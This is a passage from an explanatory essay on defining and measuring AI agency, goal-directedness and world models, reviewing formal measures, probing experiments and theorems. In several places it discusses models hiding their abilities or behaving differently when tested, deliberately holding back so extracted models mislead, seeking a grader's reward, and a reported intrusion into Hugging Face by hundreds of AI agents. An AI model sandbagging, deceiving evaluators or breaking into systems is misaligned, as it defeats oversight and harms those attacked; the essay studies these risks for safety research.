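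Similarly, most networks trained by reinforcement learning are not agents under this definition, but the process that trains them is. Developers often stop adjusting a network after training, so its policy won't change if its actions start to have different effects. Training in a different environment, though, would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues consider this distinction important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

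This result is a problem for anyone trying to identify which systems could be dangerous. The keys-and-chests network had already finished training when it went out of its way to collect useless keys. If it had been collecting something that mattered, people would have had to stop the network itself, because it would have been too late to stop the training process.

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which teaches a system to match correct answers, are not. Reinforcement learning favours outputs that are useful as means, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on what they will perceive next. A network can still do this after training has stopped. Biehl and Virgo's definition does not depend on how a machine came about. Which definition is better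 depends on the question. Someone choosing a training method needs to know what the whole process adapts to, while someone deciding whether to release a finished network needs to know what the network will do.

### Language models that adapt to what they read

A deployed language model is usually frozen too, but it responds to its context, which is everything it has read and written so far in a conversation or task. If a user tells it that a program's "save" command now deletes the file, a capable model will normally stop using that command, whereas a thermostat can't be told that its heater now cools the room.

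Whether this counts as adapting a policy depends on what "policy" means. If a policy is a rule that covers every possible history, the model's policy stays the same, because it already included what to do after reading such a message. But if a policy is the rule the model follows from now on, given what it has read, the policy has changed.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of a slot-machine program supports the second reading. The program repeatedly chooses an arm and observes the payout. Its code never changes, but the first payout affects its second choice. Kenton and colleagues combine the rounds into a single model in which the program's decision rule responds to how the machine pays, and their procedure then marks the choice as a decision. Similarly, a frozen language model can be an agent on this definition to the extent that it adapts to information in its context, such as the results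 of its earlier actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency", which concerns how a system behaves and not whether it has experiences.

The experiment on reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues was close to moving the mouse's cheese. They changed what copies of a model had read about the grader, and a version from late in training changed its behaviour far more in response than an earlier version did. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, then, the later version adapted much more to how its actions would affect its score. (The researchers did this through further training on documents, so their result doesn't show that the model would adapt as much to something in its context.)

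Researchers could adapt the free-cheese test to check whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake. They could add documents describing the grader's scores as having no further consequences, then see whether the model still does what the grader rewards.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model that fails to adapt may not have believed what it read, or may have recognised the test and hidden its usual behaviour. Failing to adapt in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a capable model is not an agent.

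### Does the answer depend on the observer?

The result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on which variables the experimenters include. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the experimenters leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If they leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer then seems to want that particular thermometer for its own sake.

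The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. The agent that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' experiment consisted of an actor and a critic. The procedure finds two agents in such a system if the model includes both parts in detail, but a model with fewer variables can accurately describe the system as a single agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from an account by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions. Each of them, they argue, requires a choice by the observer:

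- An agent is an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one might count as part of the person or as part of the world. With a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole program or only around its last few layers, and even which policy is optimal can depend on this choice.
- An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. To apply this to less obvious cases, an observer has to choose a set of causal variables, and Kenton and colleagues' results show that different choices can give different answers.
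- An agent has goals or norms. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have exactly that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all. The observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts its behaviour in pursuit of its goals. A fixed policy that does different things in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

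The last choice also arose for language models. Abel and colleagues call a set of all four choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of a reference frame and a formal proof of their claim to later work.

They are right that an observer has to make these choices, and anyone who calls an AI system an agent should state them. But they go too far in calling the choices arbitrary, if that means every frame is as good as any other. Treating a rock as an agent that wants to convince people it is a rock predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict more precisely.

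### Choosing a frame that predicts well

Abel and colleagues mention one way to choose a frame, which is to formalise Dennett's idea and pick the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. One of Orseau and colleagues' experiments shows how this could work. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon, but turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the path is about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. If the observer allows agents to change their goals occasionally, the path is about 700 trillion times more probable for an agent than for a device. The verdict depends on the frame, but the second frame predicts the path far better, so the observer has a good reason to choose it.

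This still depends partly on an observer, who has to decide what is worth predicting. For safety, the most important predictions are about situations that a system hasn't been in before, including people trying to stop it. A frame that predicts past behaviour well may not predict behaviour in these new situations. For example, the training mazes hardly showed whether the keys-and-chests network had learned to collect keys or to open chests. Observers should therefore judge frames by how well they predict what happens after a change, and experiments like moving the cheese are most useful for testing this.

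When many copies of an AI system work together, the hardest choice is where to draw the agent's boundary. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the July 2026 intrusion as the work of a single agent, but *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reported that roughly 700 agents took part and belonged to a larger hierarchy. It is unclear whether the agent was each instance or the whole group.

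Kenton and colleagues' procedure would treat copies that share a utility as one agent. They regard this as an error, since it also merges a person with a robot that is trying to satisfy that person's preferences, and they hope to correct it. A more flexible approach is to treat as the agent whichever system gives the best prediction for the question at hand. To predict what one copy will write next, it is usually best to treat that copy as the agent, because its own context determines what it writes. Whether switching off ten copies would end the project depends on whether the others would take over their work. If they would, treating the group as the agent gives the better prediction.

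## Can goal-directedness be measured?

We can know where an agent begins and ends without knowing how strongly it pursues any goal. Levine would like definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for people to measure both in an AI system. Until those exist, the length of task a system can complete serves as a stopgap, but it measures the system's capability rather than its goals. Several research groups have tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour.

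### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation has four steps:

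1. Pick the variables that might be the system's decisions and a utility function that they might serve.
2. For every average utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) Each of these policies represents an agent with a certain level of competence and assumes nothing else about it.
3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts the system's actual choices, and take the average logarithm of the probability it gives them.
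4. Subtract the result of giving every option the same probability.

In symbols,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from step 2, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

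Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so its average utility is 0.6. The policies in step 2 have the same form as Ortega's formula with an even default, so they go to the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$. Setting $\beta = \log 2$ makes this 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. With natural logarithms, step 3 gives

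$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Guessing at random gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the mouse scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same number other than zero, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method that fixed $\beta$ at 1 would fail this test. For the perfect mouse, the result of step 3 would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.02 with doubled ones, although both describe the same preferences.
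- A policy that chooses at random scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one gets the highest possible score. That maximum grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options can score up to 6.9, because a longer task offers more evidence.
- A system scores 0 for any utility function that it cannot affect.

The first property has an odd result. Multiplying the utility function by −1 turns wanting cheese into wanting to avoid it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because perfect avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than perfect pursuit. They also mention the simple fix of making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. Anyone using MEG for safety would want this fix, since an assistant that always follows instructions and one that always does the opposite would otherwise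 score the same.

### When nobody knows the goal

Often there is no obvious utility function to test. For example, a content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences in a direction nobody has guessed. The observer can then choose some variables and take the highest score over every utility function that depends on them. With the mouse and the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions to try: wanting cheese, avoiding it, and being indifferent.

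The choice of variables used to measure goal-directedness is crucial. If they include the system's own actions, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes, just as a twitching robot maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal very little, so an evaluator would have to score it on the text's effects.

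MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about distant goals. If a system can influence a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcomes as towards the later one. An agent pursuing an outcome next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards outcomes tomorrow, so evaluators can find evidence without waiting a week. But they have to include everything tomorrow through which the agent's actions can affect next week's outcome.

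To try out the measure, the researchers used a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. They made the goal between one and four squares long and scored the best policy for each version:

| Length of goal | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
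| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A longer goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better. (The 34.3 in the first row should be no lower than the 37.8, but the search for the best-fitting goal doesn't always find it.)

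A policy that aimed for the goal but acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the actual goal. This is probably because the policies in step 2 make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a random slip is as likely to be serious as minor. So an agent can clearly be trying to reach a goal and still get a low score because it fails in an unexpected way.

MEG also measures goal-directedness only in the situations a system encounters. The keys-and-chests network would have scored well for opening chests in its training mazes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement after changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do when they move the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation may be intractable for large problems and requires running other policies in the same environment.

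### Separating effort from ability

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be careless, or it may be bad at measuring blocks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by first finding out what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as its tendency to use the capabilities it has towards a goal that someone gives it:

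$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and the maximum is the best average result for an agent with the model's capabilities.

In one task, the model has three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings have a typical error of about 10%. The researchers also record the model's errors in a separate task where it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then run 10,000 simulations that add errors like these to the true heights and stack the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it can.

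With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose we estimate from a model's errors that it could average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, or $1.2/1.8 \approx 0.67$. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm, and reaches that average, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

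In the second task, the model gets the heights and must split all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. Its subtasks are listing the possible splits, working out their heights and picking the best. In the third task, the model must also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears. The last task combines all of this with measuring.

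Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. The most common failing was to stop measuring too soon. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

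The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

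*GDM paper*, an online discussion of these results, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, and above 70% for GPT-4. Scores above 95% can't rise much, so the test can't show whether newer models are more goal-directed unless the tasks are made harder. The method also works only for tasks that divide neatly into subtasks. One suggested use is to catch a model hiding its abilities, since its score would be unexpectedly low, but this works only if the model holds back more on the full task than on the subtasks. Otherwise, the estimate of its capability falls too, and it may still look fully goal-directed.

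The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given the model other goals, such as keeping its answers short, that compete with careful measurement. A low score could therefore mean that the model is strongly pursuing a different goal, which is the possibility that most worries safety researchers.

A less mathematical test is whether a goal persists. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One of its scales grades how well a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. Grading a system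 this way depends more on the evaluator's judgement than applying a formula does, but it bears more directly on whether people could stop the system.

### Looking inside the model

A model can also fail because it has misunderstood its situation, just as someone who walks to a shop that has moved is still trying to get to the shop. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore compared a model's actions with what it seemed to believe. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a grid as text. The model had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. It made the optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

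Adding a useless key did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt's explanation of how keys open doors may also have contributed. Like the keys-and-chests network, the model went after keys it didn't need, although here the prompt stated the goal explicitly.

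To study the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. From the activity just before the model began to reason, one probe predicted whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right for roughly 70% of squares, and for 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe was right for only 39%. The better probe identified the goal square at least 83% of the time but often labelled nearby squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at identifying walls.

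The researchers then used the probe to reconstruct the model's apparent map of the whole grid. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, with 87% of moves optimal on the real grid and 83% on the map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to restricting the probe to one goal square when the model's information is vague. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also let more moves count as optimal.

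Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. It got the next move right 42% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66% using activity from afterward. But it predicted the next five moves better from the activity before reasoning, getting all five right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to have at least a rough plan before it starts to reason, and reasoning makes the next step clearer.

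The probe results don't show that the model uses the information the probes found. To test that, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Changing a single layer of the network never altered the model's move in 456 attempts. Changing every layer at once did, if they made the change where the model read the grid or just before its answer. But replacing everything the model has recorded about the grid is much like showing it a different grid. The researchers found no particular place in the model where editing the rough map they had read from it would redirect it.

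*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tries to detect goal-directedness without identifying a particular goal. It compares two methods of producing a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second picks a policy at random. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely the first method is to produce it than the second. If both methods are equally common and a classifier gives a 90% probability that the policy came from the first, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

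Sparse rewards, which an agent receives in only a few situations, should favour policies that look further ahead. Xu and Rivera therefore trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback either on every token (a fragment of text) or on one random token in each example. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even for models trained on a different set of problems. The classifier was detecting the type of training a model had received, however, and Xu and Rivera did not show that feedback on a single token makes a language model pursue goals.

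### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They use several variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, some of which the 2024 theorems already answer.

If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. But by MacDermott and colleagues' third property, this mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but harmless, because a score of 0 is the bottom of the scale and means that the behaviour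 provides no evidence of the goal. The mouse may still want cheese, but its behaviour in this grid can't show that. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a stone in place of the mouse would also score 0.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The theorem covers this case because every policy has the same expected utility, so only the random policy is left in step 2 and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem applies, because one could model the mouse's moves as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility, but the proof requires only that the expected utilities be equal. Everitt and colleagues' measure, as it stands, can't handle such cases. The best a stone can do is no better than chance, so the formula divides zero by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure might work here because it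 allows for limited capabilities, but that allowance doesn't prevent the division by zero.

The theorems do not determine how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want it now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. If two goals predict the same behaviour, they get the same score. Similarly, in the cliff experiment, the policy was optimal for a goal of four squares, but a narrower goal fitted it better. The researchers knew the actual goal only because they had set it.

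Goal-directedness is harder to measure in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that an observer can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then use its behaviour to work out what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. Many combinations of the two may fit its behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one is correct.

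An observer can rule out some goals by experiment, for instance by offering the mouse yellow plastic or making the cheese available only tomorrow. Finer distinctions between goals will always remain, and many don't matter for safety. Someone trying to stop a system from stealing money may not need to know whether it values money for its own sake. But, as with keys and chests, an observer can't easily tell in advance which distinctions will matter.

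MEG also requires a causal graph without loops, and Rajcic and Søgaard give an example that has one. Two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, so each decision depends on the other. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can deal with some of these cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

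If the mice take turns, an observer can score one of them by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment. This leaves out how the second mouse would adapt if the first behaved differently, so the objection still applies to groups of AI agents that respond to each other, like those that attacked Hugging Face. But it shows only that people may be unable to calculate a score. There may still be something to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent.

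Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals, because two systems may implement the same goal in completely different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might learn to look for something yellow and so find cheese, without representing cheese. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each network had learned.

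This is weak evidence against other probes, most of which use a network's activity while it runs rather than its weights. Arghal and colleagues' probe did find the goal's approximate position. But the model had just been given the goal's location as input, and having that information is different from having a desire to reach the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how agents behave together in realistic simulations instead of probing them for goals. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a strength of formal measures, because they make the observer's interpretation explicit and relative to particular candidate goals. This is a good reply to the charge that such scores are merely subjective, since two observers who agree on the variables, candidate goals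 and test situations should calculate the same score. But a low score offers little reassurance, because the system may be pursuing a goal that neither of them included.

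## What must a capable agent contain?

Measures of goal-directedness score how well a candidate goal explains a system's behaviour. Some researchers start from competence instead, and try to prove that any system that does well in enough different situations must hold certain information about the world, whatever its design or training.

An early attempt to answer this question was the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal controller always responds to the same state in the same way. Such a controller could even do the same thing in every state. Their own theorem comes much closer to showing that a good controller must contain a model.

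### Learning from a switching point

Suppose a patient has one of two hidden conditions. Treatment A cures 90% of patients with the first condition and 20% with the second. Treatment B cures 30% and 80%. An experimenter gives patients the second condition with probability $\alpha$, and tells the agent what $\alpha$ is. The chances of a cure are

$$A: 0.9 - 0.7\alpha, \qquad B: 0.3 + 0.5\alpha.$$

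These are equal at $\alpha = 0.5$, so an optimal agent switches from A to B there. An agent that switched at two thirds would be acting as if B cured only 50% of patients with the second condition, assuming its other three estimates were right.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the observer already knows the utility function, which here means the four cure rates. The switching points reveal how the rest of the world works. Suppose the experimenter gives patients a certain gene. With probability $q$ their condition then develops naturally, and otherwise the experimenter forces the second condition. If the gene leads to the second condition with probability $p$, the agent should switch when

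$$qp + (1-q) = 0.5.$$

A switch at $q = 0.625$ means $p$ is 0.2. If the experimenter removes the gene and the agent switches at $q = 0.833$, then $p$ is 0.4 without the gene. The gene therefore affects which condition people get, and the observer learns this just by watching the agent choose treatments.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that feed into the utility. Choosing a treatment doesn't change which condition the patient had. Most control tasks, such as driving, break this condition.
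- The best decision depends on how the environment works.
- The agent does well after every change of a certain kind, and knows which change has happened. Each change sets a variable to a fixed value, or transforms it without regard to the other variables. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these changes and with losing some of its observations.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the observer can infer from an optimal agent's choices every causal link and probability among the variables that influence the utility. The exceptions involve exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the results vary but never their average. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the observer gets an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

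Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to find out what is different. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms, and so must any medical AI with the same ability. Richens and Everitt also tested their procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover causal models from the agents' decisions.

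Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that other researchers have extended the theorem to decisions that do alter the environment. They study an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose the way out of one building is left at a certain junction, and the way out of another is right at an identical junction. An agent that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes the two buildings. Suppose also that the buildings are equally likely, the agent always reaches the junction, and later rewards are not discounted. If the agent's average loss in each building is at most 10% of the loss from a wrong turn, an observer who read its memory at the junction could name the building correctly at least 90% of the time.

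### Long chains of sub-goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a chain of sub-goals, or a choice between several chains. For every goal with chains of up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

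Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, then closes again. The observer asks the robot to push the door ten times. Before starting, the robot must press a blue button to aim for at most $r$ openings or a red button to aim for more than $r$.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
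| 4 | 85% | 15% |

As $r$ rises, an optimal robot switches from red to blue at 3. The observer can then calculate that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. A robot that only has to be half as likely to succeed as the best one could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer learns less from seeing where it switches.

Longer chains give better estimates. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and $\hat{P}$ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

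$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When the probability is 0.5 and the agent does half as well as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 for chains of 101 sub-goals and 0.01 for chains of 10,001. This bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sub-goals, even for agents that usually fail.

An agent that only ever has to reach a goal in its next step doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't put any useful limit on those probabilities by watching such an agent.

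They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, training agents on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the longest chain that the agent handled well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning a model by acting randomly, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The result also holds when the agent can't see the state, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. For example, a robot that can't tell whether a door has opened must still know how often it opens in order to press the right button, though it may reach its goal without ever knowing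 that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the hidden workings of its world. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) shows that an agent in a partly hidden environment that resets must at least encode a model that predicts its observations, if it is optimal for a rich enough class of goals.

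### Models in pieces

Real agents may be too uneven for the 2025 theorem to apply to them. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each link of a chain is only 37% as likely to complete 100 links, and less than 1% as likely to complete 500. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If an imperfect agent never randomises and its choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then for any fraction of the best possible success rate, however small, the agent will fall below that fraction on some long enough goal.

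They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when it pushes a particular door. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on goals that depend only on that transition, the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$. With chains of 100, they guaranteed an error of at most 0.67% in one experiment, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. However, the test requires a good estimate of the transition's true probability beforehand, so we can use it to confirm that an agent knows a fact but not to learn the fact ourselves.

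Lu and colleagues also tried this in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent took a nearly optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. It therefore had a good model of some parts of the maze and a poor one of others. A dangerous agent could be similar, since it needs an accurate model only of what its plan depends on. For example, an agent that breaks into websites has to understand computer networks but not cooking.

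### Where the model is, and what it is for

None of these theorems locates a model inside the system. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and that the agent might not use it to plan. If the policy were a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history, an observer could calculate the door's probability from the table, although no entry in it would contain a probability. To find out whether a neural network represents the door more recognisably, researchers have to look inside it, as they do in probing studies.

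The theorems still help us predict that an AI able to carry out long and varied tasks will probably know enough about the world to be dangerous. A narrow or short-sighted system might avoid learning a broad model of the world, but it would also lack the general competence that makes a more capable AI attractive. Richens and colleagues also see a benefit. Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the world to check an AI's plans, and people might be able to extract one from the AI itself.

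That would require the AI to try its best at the goals people set. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent does badly, an observer can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. So if an AI deliberately held back, the extracted model could be wrong in the parts that matter.

The theorems also don't show what the system would pursue if left to itself, because the observer supplies the goals. Two equally capable agents, one helpful and one hostile, would yield the same model, since it describes their shared environment.

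### Goals or mistakes?

An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model has a harder problem. The agent that switches treatments when the second condition has a probability of two thirds may want only to cure patients but underestimate B's cure rate. Or it may know all the cure rates but dislike B for some other reason, enough to give up 20 percentage points in the chance of a cure to avoid it. Both agents would choose the same treatment at every value of $\alpha$. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, even in principle.

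Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result about goals and errors. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The keys-and-chests agent, for example, could have any of these combinations:

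| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Keys | Competently |
| Open chests | Badly, because it overrates keys |
| To avoid keys | Perversely, always choosing what it likes least |
| Nothing (zero reward for everything) | By a fixed rule that ignores rewards |

The last row works for every possible behaviour, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce any policy. Even a perfectly rational planner fits, since every action is optimal when the reward is always zero.

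Collecting more data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. Choosing the simplest explanation probably doesn't rule out the silly ones either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the agent's behaviour. The zero-reward explanation needs little more than that, only an instruction to ignore rewards. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, so it is probably longer. And if an agent wants something and plans fairly well, the explanation that it wants the exact opposite and plans perversely is only slightly longer, because it just adds two minus signs.

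This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. But the minus signs alone show that simplicity can't reliably separate a goal from its opposite.

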